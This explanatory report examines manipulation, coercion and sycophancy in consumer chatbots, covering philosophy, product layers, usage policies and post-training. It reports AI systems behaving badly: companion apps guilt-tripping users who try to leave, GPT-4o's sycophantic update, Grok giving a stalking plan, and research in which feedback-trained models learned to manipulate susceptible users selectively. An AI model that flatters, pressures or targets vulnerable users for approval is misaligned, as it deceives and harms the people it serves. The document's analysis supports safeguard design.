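# Design safeguards against manipulation and coercion in consumer AI products

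## What manipulation and coercion mean in a consumer AI product

Consumer AI products are programs that companies offer directly to the public and that answer in ordinary language. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies design or market for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. All of them influence their users, and most of that influence is harmless or welcome. A design-level safeguard protects against the rest through the way a company builds the product, whether or not the user has read or obeys any rule.

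Suppose a woman has spent an hour with a companion app and types that she is going to bed. The app replies that nights are lonely without her and asks if she could stay a little longer. She can still close the app. Researchers have measured how often companion apps answer a goodbye with replies like this one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of companions that describe themselves as hurt or fearful when a user deletes or neglects an account, and of Replika users who feel guilt and shame at "abandoning" theirs. No employee wrote the reply the woman received, so a designer who wants to prevent similar ones needs to find out which part of the product produced it. The designer first needs to know what, if anything, is wrong with it.

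### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons she can assess for herself. Manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement. Coercion gets her to comply through threats, penalties or the removal of her acceptable alternatives.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to cancel her subscription. It would be persuading her if it said that the free plan lacks the voice feature she used on twelve days last month, because she can check the claim and decide that she doesn't care. It would be manipulating her if it said, "I thought you were different from the people who gave up on me," because that works through guilt and gives her nothing to check. It would be coercing her if it threatened to send her private conversations to everyone in her address book if she cancelled.

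Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on coercion. Somewhat simplified, the coercer wants to keep someone from doing something and tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining. She finds this credible and refrains, partly for that reason. An ordinary offer has the same structure, since "pay, or no holiday" and "pay, or I hurt you" are both conditional proposals. The usual way to tell them apart is to use a baseline. A threat leaves the person who refuses worse off than she would normally have been, and an offer does not.

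Suppose the companion app warns that two years of conversations will vanish unless the user renews. If storage was always part of the paid plan, the company is offering to keep selling a service, but if storage was free until the company changed its terms last week, the warning looks much more like a threat. Software companies largely decide what counts as normal in their products, so they can change the baseline and then cite the new one as justification.

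Nozick's analysis of coercion fits product design badly in two ways. First, it counts only successful coercion, while a safeguard has to act on the attempt, which some philosophers call "coerciveness". Second, it limits coercion to proposals. Others include direct constraint, since prison walls and penalties for escape both serve to keep prisoners in. This broader definition would cover a man who changes the password on his partner's only phone without making a threat.

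The goodnight message is not coercion, because the woman loses nothing by leaving. Whether it is manipulation depends on which philosopher one asks.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most theories into three rough families. On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover little more than subliminal advertising, if such advertising worked. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more usable version, defining manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition wrongly excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice. It also excludes the goodnight message, at least for a woman who can see what the line is for. Broadening the idea of bypassing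 reason to include every non-rational influence would cover the message, but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, with lying as a special case. Noggle defended a version of this view in 1996, on which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. The result may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The goodnight message counts as manipulation on this view because guilt about going to sleep is misplaced, whatever one thinks of the software. Some trickery theorists require that the manipulator regard the induced state as faulty, while others require that it really be faulty. The second, objective standard is far easier to apply to chatbots, because an evaluator can check whether praise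 was accurate but has no comparably simple way to check what a model "regards" as accurate.

The trickery view also misses some cases, because peer pressure and emotional blackmail can work without creating any false belief. The pressure account covers these cases by treating manipulation as pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug, neither persuaded nor forced, because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Most defenders of this account claim only that such pressure is one way to manipulate.

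The accounts differ on flattery, such as a chatbot calling a user's business plan brilliant. On the trickery account, this is objectionable only if the plan is poor, because the user is then led to a false belief. A theorist of hidden influence would ask whether the user knows that the product leans towards agreement, and might accept the flattery if he does. On the pressure account, praise is manipulative only when the user has to earn it by complying, because it otherwise imposes no penalty. The trickery account gives the most direct reason to object to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

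Emotional appeals are harder still to classify. "Your sister would probably like to hear from you" may stir a feeling that fits the facts. If it does, a trickery theorist would not object, but on the loosest bypassing account it is manipulative because it appeals to feeling at all. One could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then someone has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

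The definition that opened this discussion, with its "bypassing or exploiting", is deliberately broad enough to take in trickery and pressure alike. Joel Rudinow proposed something similar in 1978: deception, or playing on a supposed weakness. Definitions of this kind cover the cases better than any single account, and they leave unexplained what the cases have in common. For product design that seems a price worth paying. Anne Barnhill has argued that applied ethics often needs agreement on a definition less than it needs someone to isolate the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Engineers can work on a feature. (Legislators, who need wording that a court can apply, have written definitions of their own.)

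Some accounts of manipulation require that the manipulator intend to lead the target astray, but there may be no one who intended anything by the goodnight message. The encyclopedia's example is an algorithm that tries out variations of content, interface and notifications and keeps whichever raise engagement. It could settle on forms of influence that anyone would call manipulation if a person used them, although no person chose them. One can refuse to call this manipulation, or drop the requirement of intent. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without care for whether it shows the target any reasons, which suits products better than either option. On a related view, the test is whether the designers took enough care to keep the system from influencing people in such ways. Both views allow one to find fault with a product by examining how people built it, without settling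 whether it has a mind.

### The layers of a product

A chatbot is built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations. The model first learns from an enormous body of writing, including many scenes in which lovers beg each other to stay. In post-training, developers then shape its behaviour with examples, ratings and written principles. The operator, the business that runs the product, adds standing instructions in a system prompt, which users normally do not see. The operator may not be the company that trained the model. An instruction such as "You are Mia, affectionate and a little clingy" would be enough to explain much of a chatbot's pleading when a user tries to leave.

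Classifiers are models that sort messages, conversations or accounts into categories, such as "possible crisis", so that the product can respond differently. Memory stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. The interface is everything the user sees and touches, including the typing dots, the notifications and the position of the exit button. Account and age settings determine which version of the product each person gets. The outermost layer is the business model, which is how the company earns money. It shapes what the company measures and counts as an improvement.

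In the goodnight example, the interface sends the woman's message to a server. Software there looks up her account, which lists her as an adult with companion mode switched on, and combines the system prompt, a few stored notes (she lives alone, her mother died in the spring) and the recent conversation into one long text. A classifier scans her message for signs of crisis and finds none. The model then generates a reply. A second classifier checks it for sexual and violent content but has no category for guilt, so the reply goes through. The interface shows typing dots, then the line about lonely nights, and ten minutes later a notification. Months earlier, the company had compared several versions of the character and kept the one with the longest sessions.

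Any layer in that chain could be responsible, and the practical way to find out which is to change one at a time. If the pleading disappears under a neutral system prompt, the operator's instructions were probably the cause. If it persists, training becomes a more likely cause, and if only long-standing users receive it, memory does. Such a comparison needs many replies. *AI Chatbots*, a 2026 report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, notes that it is often hard or impossible to know with certainty how a model arrived at a specific output.

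There is more theory than measurement about which layers matter most. Knox and colleagues offer several possible causes as hypotheses for others to test: training data that already display the trait, optimisation for engagement (an explicit aim of the chatbot XiaoIce), commercial incentives, and the wish to make characters believable. JCOTS associates emotional and relational risks with sycophancy, human-like design, features that prolong conversation and weak ways of disengaging, but finds little evidence so far of cause and effect across a population. It also sees no useful policy distinction between companion apps and general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from technology and features they share.

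A dark pattern is a design feature that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. Designers usually look for dark patterns in buttons and menus, but Luria (2025) argues in an opinion piece, *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, that in a chatbot they are in the human-like replies. An audit of the woman's app that covered only the screens would find an exit button in the right place and miss the sentence above it.

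### Who acts on whom

So far the product has acted on its own user. The person who suffers is not always the one holding the phone, though.

A user can use the product against someone else. A husband might ask a chatbot to draft messages that will make his wife doubt her memory, or he might read her conversations with it. Coercive control is a continuing pattern of monitoring, isolation and intimidation by which one person dominates another, and a chatbot may be one of several tools used in it. A group can also use the product to pressure one of its members. Relatives in a shared chat might ask the assistant to sum up "what the family thinks" about the one cousin who won't agree to sell the house, and the summary makes their pressure seem to her to come from a neutral party. An outsider can also use AI to deceive a user, as when a fraudster keeps up dozens of online romances with generated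 messages.

A safeguard built for one of these situations may be useless in another. Training a model not to plead with its user does nothing for the wife, who may not have an account. The user in her case is satisfied with the product, and the safeguard has to work against what he asks for. The cousin is a user, but so are the people pressuring her, and the assistant serves them all. The fraudster may be using another company's model, in which case the victim's own chatbot can do little more than warn, and only if the victim shows it the messages.

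### Vulnerability

Vulnerability is a condition that leaves a person less able than usual to notice, weigh or resist an influence, so the same message can amuse one person and keep another awake at night. Some vulnerability comes from lasting traits, such as young age, a cognitive impairment or a long illness. Luria suggests that neurodiverse people, and teenagers with limited experience of relationships, may be more open to emotional manipulation by chatbots. She also recounts a Reuters report on a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York.

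Vulnerability can also be a passing state, such as grief, isolation or a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects vulnerability to accounts of manipulation as trickery and as pressure. Trickery works best on people less able to see through it, and pressure works best on people already in a desperate financial, social or emotional position. Some tactics also create the vulnerability they exploit. Gaslighting, for example, makes a person distrust her own judgement, which makes her easier to manipulate again.

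Protections tied to age alone miss people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as a recent bereavement. A product can record a birth year in an account setting, but the only sign of a bereavement may be in what the person writes. JCOTS found documented emotional and relational harms among adults as well as minors, and describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

The opposite mistake is to infer manipulation too quickly from choices we would not make ourselves. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's criticism that two economists did this, often with the choices of poorer people. A lonely man's enjoyment of his companion app does not by itself show that he is being manipulated.

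### How many people use these products

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and 44% used ChatGPT. Far fewer used chatbots for emotional support or advice (10%) or for companionship (4%) (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The 14% figure in the JCOTS report appears to be the sum of the 10% and the 4%, which would double-count anyone who does both.

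Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, including 36% of nine-year-olds. These figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,211 young people. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Few of these teenage users seem captivated, as only 11% said they enjoyed it "a lot".

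It is much less certain how many young people go to chatbots for comfort. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support from one. The same survey, of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots at all, Courthouse News reported. A year later the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect growth in use, but the surveys also covered different ages and worded their questions differently. One 17-year-old told NPR that when she is overwhelmed she has a chatbot put her tasks in order. She would fit JED's description, but might well not call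 this emotional support.

In the JED data, students who used AI while in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research cautioned that the chatbots may be contributing to the distress or the distress may be leading students to use them, and the survey cannot separate the two. In either case, people in a bad state make up a larger share of the users who come for comfort than of users overall.

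## What usage policies can and cannot do

A usage policy is a provider's written set of rules for what users and business customers may do with its product. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that operators of public computers, websites and online platforms had such rules long before AI companies did, and enforced them unevenly.

A policy protects someone only if the company has written a rule that covers the conduct, someone notices a breach and confirms it, and a sanction follows. A husband who asks a Google chatbot for messages that will make his wife doubt her memory breaks a rule against harassment and intimidation. According to the help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google looks for breaches with automated systems and human reviewers, notifies the user once it has confirmed one, and may restrict his use of its AI products or his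 whole Google account after repeated violations. He can appeal. The written process covers every step, but it gives his wife no role.

### What the rules cover

Companies' usage policies differ most on manipulation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". The examples listed underneath are cheating at school, fraud, political campaigning and automated high-stakes decisions. None of them closely resembles a companion app that pleads with users to keep talking when they want to go to bed.

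Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from deploying a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". That clause doesn't require proof of intent. Another clause, on products that deceive people, applies only where there is "the intent of causing emotional harm", and a company that just wanted longer sessions could deny having that intent.

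Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers fraud, impersonation and other deception but has no clause on manipulating people. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which governs the chatbot Grok, has no such clause either, though it lists "manipulating" among the things users must not do to the service.

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all explicitly prohibit harassment. SpaceXSI's policy explicitly prohibits stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details), but covers other harassment only through a general ban on "harmful, or abusive activities". *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI prohibits sexual harassment, grooming and sexual extortion.

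The policies' protections for vulnerable people mostly cover children. OpenAI, for example, bans promoting unhealthy diets to minors, shaming their bodies, and sexual or violent roleplay involving them. The wording for adults is less detailed. Anthropic prohibits abusive practices that exploit people on the basis of "age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation", and gives pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples. A reviewer would have to decide whether a recent bereavement counts as a social situation.

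Business customers usually accept the same prohibitions as everyone else, plus some extra duties. Anthropic requires any consumer chatbot built on its model Claude to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, and sets further guidelines for products that serve minors. OpenAI forbids businesses to offer tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. SpaceXSI has separate terms for enterprises, and people who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead.

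### Who is bound, and who never agreed

Most of these rules govern what customers do. When a company runs its own model in its own companion app and the app guilt-trips a user, the user has broken no rule. The company wrote the policy and operates the app, but it did not write the policy to restrict its own conduct.

OpenAI is a partial exception because its classifiers score the model's outputs against the usage policies as well as the behaviour specification, a provider's written account of how its model should behave. McGlynn and colleagues infer that rules written for users constrain the model too. How much they constrain it depends on what the classifiers can recognise, and someone has to train them to recognise tactics such as guilt-tripping.

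Contracts can also shift responsibility to the user. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) count both what a person types and what Grok replies as "User Content", and make the user responsible for all of it. The user also accepts sole responsibility for any impact of using the service, including "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". It is hard to see how a private person could do this for a model she can't inspect. Users aged 13 to 17 need a parent's permission, and the parent becomes responsible for everything the teenager does with the service.

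When a man uses a chatbot to write manipulative messages to his wife, she has not agreed to the chatbot's usage policy. The company does not notify her when it confirms a breach, and only he can appeal. Companies do accept reports of harmful output, but the messages look like ordinary texts from her husband, and to report them she would need to know that a chatbot wrote them and which one.

### Noticing a breach

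A company can catch only the violations it looks for. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, which lets other firms' software send text to Google's model and receive replies. It describes automated scans for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Staff may review a project by hand if it consistently shows suspicious activity. Google keeps the prompts and replies for 55 days for this purpose. Manipulation is not among the examples. By the end of a year-long campaign of small humiliations, the records of the first ten months would be gone.

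Some companies barely check whether users break their usage policies. An employee of an unnamed technology firm told McGlynn and colleagues in December 2025 that the firm treated what people type to its chatbot as private and, apart from scanning for child sexual abuse material, ran no classifiers that would pass violations to his team. The firm's reasoning is understandable, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a system that searches conversations for coercion will also read those of the people being coerced. But a firm with this policy will rarely learn that someone has broken its rule on harassment unless somebody reports it.

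Outsiders could do some of the testing, but usage policies discourage them. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI forbids people to bypass its safeguards unless they have written consent or belong to an official test team. These rules give a company grounds to act against people who attack its systems. However, a charity that wants to measure a policy's effect by checking whether a chatbot will help a stalker may breach that policy.

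Enforcement figures don't establish how well usage policies work. Google's description of its enforcement procedure gives no number for violations found, accounts restricted or appeals upheld. The easiest figure for a company to publish is the number of accounts it closed, but this is a poor measure of abuse. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot to harass someone in one year, and the company catches and bans 100 of them. The next year 900 people do so, and a better classifier catches 300. Bans have tripled even though fewer people harassed someone, and most of the harassers kept their accounts in both years. The count also treats a man who returns twice under new names as three accounts, and it leaves out the people he harassed. It wouldn't include cases where the product itself manipulated users, because no account holder did anything wrong. Threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse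 they have stopped, cover only cases the company selected, so they can show that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is.

### After the decision

Sanctions tend to come late because they respond to violations. Google may impose restrictions after repeated violations, so the husband has probably sent several messages before he faces any. Anthropic has a wider range of responses, from warnings to slower or limited access, suspension and termination. It also blocks some outputs as the model produces them, before they can cause harm. This blocking is a design safeguard that enforces a written rule.

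Banning a user can be sensible and still achieve little. Anthropic prohibits evading a ban with a new or borrowed account, but someone who has already broken one rule may break this one too. He can also switch to a competitor, or to a model that anyone can download and run at home. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) raises a similar concern that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. The group campaigns for a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Its evidence that teenagers may move to such chatbots is only suggestive, because it shows just that companion apps allowing romantic or sexual roleplay are popular with them.

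### Published rules and observed behaviour

McGlynn and colleagues compared companies' public documents with tests of their chatbots by journalists, charities and other researchers. They covered ChatGPT, Grok, Replika, Character.AI and Chub AI, a site for user-made characters, and focused on violence against women and girls, including abuse that a chatbot starts, assists, acts out or normalizes. They concluded that terms of service on this subject are "works of fiction".

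Character.AI is a clear example of the limits of usage policies. Its rules banned pornography, grooming and sexual harassment but did not explicitly address rape or incest as a storyline, and no public document governed what the model itself might write in an abusive roleplay. Testers from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, found Character.AI's companions engaging in sexual behaviour with teenagers' accounts. The limits on those accounts in text appeared to be missing altogether in voice mode. The prohibitions covered the service, but developers still had to build a filter for each way of using it.

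xAI's contract with Grok's users forbade stalking, but xAI instructed the model in its system prompt to "assume good intent" and to refuse only where a user clearly intended certain prohibited activities. This made Grok less likely to refuse requests for help with stalking. When investigators asked how a stalker would pursue a former partner, it produced a staged plan. xAI had published refusal rates for requests about weapons, hacking, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but McGlynn and colleagues found no indication that it had tested whether Grok would help with stalking. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in January, citing poor age verification and failing content moderation in an app rated suitable for ages 13 and up.

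Usage policies have gaps partly because of how companies are organised. Abuse of a partner may involve harassment, sexual content and privacy at once, and companies often give each of these to a different policy team. One industry interviewee described the person responsible for problems that span teams as "bolted-on" and typically arguing against four specialists. Detection software then has the same gaps, because companies train classifiers to detect what their policies define. If a policy bans images of sexual violence but has no rule on remarks that trivialise rape, nobody builds a classifier for the remarks.

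McGlynn and colleagues' most serious criticism in *Invisible No More* is that Character.AI, by making users solely responsible, "frames a model safety problem as a user misuse problem". They say much the same of xAI. Like them, I would not excuse the users. The husband is responsible for what he sends his wife. But in many of the documented cases, nobody had bypassed a safeguard, and the model was following its operating instructions when it complied. A contract that mentions only the user's part therefore misrepresents how the text was produced.

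The analysis relies on public documents and other people's tests, so it can establish that a chatbot has produced something its maker prohibits, but not how often. Companies may also have confidential safeguards, and some of the rules have changed since March 2026. The gap in the policies is easier to verify than the rate of failure, because anyone can read a policy and see whether it places any duty on the model.

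### The case for having them

Usage policies are still useful. A provider needs a reason to close an account, and a published rule lets the customer see that reason and contest it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone apparently planning violence. Without a written standard, reviewers would have to improvise, and two people who did the same thing could easily be treated differently.

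Usage policies matter most for business customers. A model's provider often has no direct relationship with the people who use an app built on the model, so its contract with the app's maker is its main way to influence how the app treats them. A company with paying users and an engineering team also has more to lose from a suspension than someone who can quickly open another free account.

Chub AI shows how weak a usage policy's hold can be. Its users can choose which company's model plays a character, and McGlynn and colleagues found that the options included OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. They cite an investigation by Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, which identified thousands of characters on the site labelled as sexualised minors. It also found that some character makers advertised their creations as working with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies behind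 all three models prohibit sexualised depictions of minors. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) added a requirement that services obtain approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, which might apply to a site of this kind.

A published policy is a public statement, and consumer law in many countries forbids companies to mislead customers about their products. A regulator can therefore hold a company to what it has promised. But most sentences in a usage policy are promises by the user, and the company's own promises tend to be few and weak. OpenAI promises to monitor and enforce its policies "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes". SpaceXSI applies safeguards "designed to support age appropriate experiences for minors as required by applicable law", which commits it to little beyond obeying the law. A regulator could more easily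 enforce a promise such as "our companions will not discourage you from leaving", because an investigator could test it quickly.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, large AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Sometimes a company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its technology may well outlast the rules it wrote for its users. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to that technology at $20 million.

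### A companion app on a rented model

In the earlier example, a woman says goodnight to her app and gets a reply about lonely nights. Her app could come from a small company that rents the model from a larger one.

The small company accepted the provider's policy when it opened its developer account. Probably nobody at the provider looked at the app before it launched. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. Its new approval rule does not apply to an app just because the app uses an OpenAI model for its features.

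Whether the app breaks a rule depends on which company's model it uses. Under Anthropic's wording, someone would have to argue that a plea to stay impairs a tired user's decision-making. OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits better, because the app stored a note about her mother's death and fed it to the model before each reply. Under Google's policy, the best argument is that the plea is deceptive because software does not get lonely, but a reviewer might reasonably find that strained.

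Someone has to notice a violation before the provider can enforce its policy. Every request passes through the provider's servers, including the system prompt that makes the character "affectionate and a little clingy". But each reply on its own is a tender message that a scan for harassment or explicit content would not catch. An analyst could find the pattern by pulling 500 goodbyes from the app's traffic and counting how many the character answered with a plea to stay. The analyst would still not see the app's notifications or know why its maker chose this version of the character.

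The woman may not know where to complain. Anthropic's policy binds the end users of products built on Claude, but Anthropic allows those products to disclose that they use AI without naming Anthropic or Claude. She may therefore be subject to the rules of a company she has never heard of and not know that it takes reports.

Contracts pass responsibility down from the model's provider. The "user" in the provider's policy includes the app's maker, who answers for what the app does. The maker's terms may then make the woman using the app responsible for her conversations, as Character.AI's and SpaceXSI's do for their customers. Yet when she typed that she was going to bed, the provider had already shaped how the model responds to a goodbye, and the maker had written the character and chosen what to measure.

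If the provider does act, a warning might do more good than the most severe sanction, cutting off the app. A cutoff would take away every user's companion overnight, including from people who had come to depend on it, and the maker could move the character to a competitor's model. After a warning, the maker could delete "a little clingy" from the system prompt, which might stop the pleading for everyone within a day if that instruction, not the model's training, was causing it.

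## Training the model not to flatter, pressure or exploit

If the companion app keeps pleading after its maker has deleted "a little clingy" from the system prompt, the cause is probably the model's training. The app's maker can do little about that, but the company that trained the model can do more, because it can use post-training to make some kinds of answers more likely than others.

### How approval turns into flattery

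OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. Developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users.

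Suppose a user asks what a chatbot thinks of his plan for a café, and he has forgotten to budget for rent. One possible answer flatters him and mentions the rent in passing. The other is candid. Each gets a mark between 0 and 1 for quality and another for approval, and the developers choose a weight, w, for approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval, and the candid one scores 0.8 and 0.5. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on approval, so both answers earn 0.7 at w = 1/3. The candid answer earns more at lower weights (0.74 to 0.66 at w = 0.2), and the flattering answer earns more at higher ones (0.75 to 0.65 at w = 0.5).

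The answers are the same in each case, and only the weight differs. A single adjustment barely changes a model, but training repeats it over an enormous number of prompts, and the model acquires a general habit of telling people what they like to hear. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Near the tie, moving w from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to reverse the result. Developers may also misjudge how much weight approval has, because if the people who rate quality also enjoy agreement, the quality score already includes some approval.

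### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

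The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the café example, this corresponds to an increase in w. OpenAI published its post-mortem a week after the event and described this explanation as an early assessment. It reported no results from removing the changes one at a time.

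OpenAI nearly caught the problem before release, when some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the model. The users' ratings were poor evidence here, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval.

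### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had reported a more alarming result in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

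Training could produce such a selective habit. A guilt trip that pleases two users in a hundred and annoys the other 98 is a bad general strategy, but it works on those two if the model can identify them from their messages. A tester who samples ordinary conversations will then mostly see good behavior. Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

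Later evidence supports part of this. The GPT-4o episode showed that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed product. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible users, so the 2% result is still based on simulated people. It did find that memory, which could help a model tell users apart, sometimes made sycophancy worse. In 2026 Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate conversations with these signs more highly than others. They gave lower ratings than usual when Claude seemed to have actually distorted their values or actions, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

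The lower ratings suggest changing the training signal as well as its weight. Suppose the café owner rates the answers again six months later, after the rent has fallen due, and his approval of the flattering answer drops to 0.4 while his approval of the candid one rises to 0.7. The candid answer now scores higher at any value of w. But few users come back to rate old advice, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Later ratings would also miss cases where users still believe something false that the chatbot told them.

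### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence of harm. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which appears from the paper's charts to mean 48 percentage points.

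They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from writers the forum had blamed. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about deception, illegality and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The figures for general advice and harmful acts count only answers that took a clear side, which were fewer than a third of the typical model's answers. The models tested are also now several generations old. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

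Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either backed or faulted them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made, with points on a seven-point scale in brackets.

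| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% (2.04) | −28% (1.45) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% (1.53) | −21% (1.03) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% (1.04) | −10% (0.49) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in both the live chat and the first experiment they were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. A company that judges its model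 by ratings and repeat visits therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral group. Each figure is the gap between people whom a model backed and people whom a model faulted, so some of it may come from the criticism rather than the backing. The 25% shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own quarrels, but nobody independent had judged who was in the right in the live chats, so some of the participants it reassured may have deserved reassurance. The live chats were the closest to ordinary use and produced the smallest effects. All of the measurements came right after a single exchange.

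### Writing down how the model should behave

To train against flattery, a developer needs a description of the behaviour it wants instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its model. Anthropic has Claude use the document to generate training conversations and to rank possible answers. OpenAI includes agreement with its own behaviour specification, the Model Spec, among its reward signals. In the café example, such a signal would add a third mark on which the candid answer does better, so the flattering one would need more approval to score higher overall.

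Askell and colleagues permit Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. That last condition is close to the trickery account of manipulation. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, they also treat that as a warning sign.

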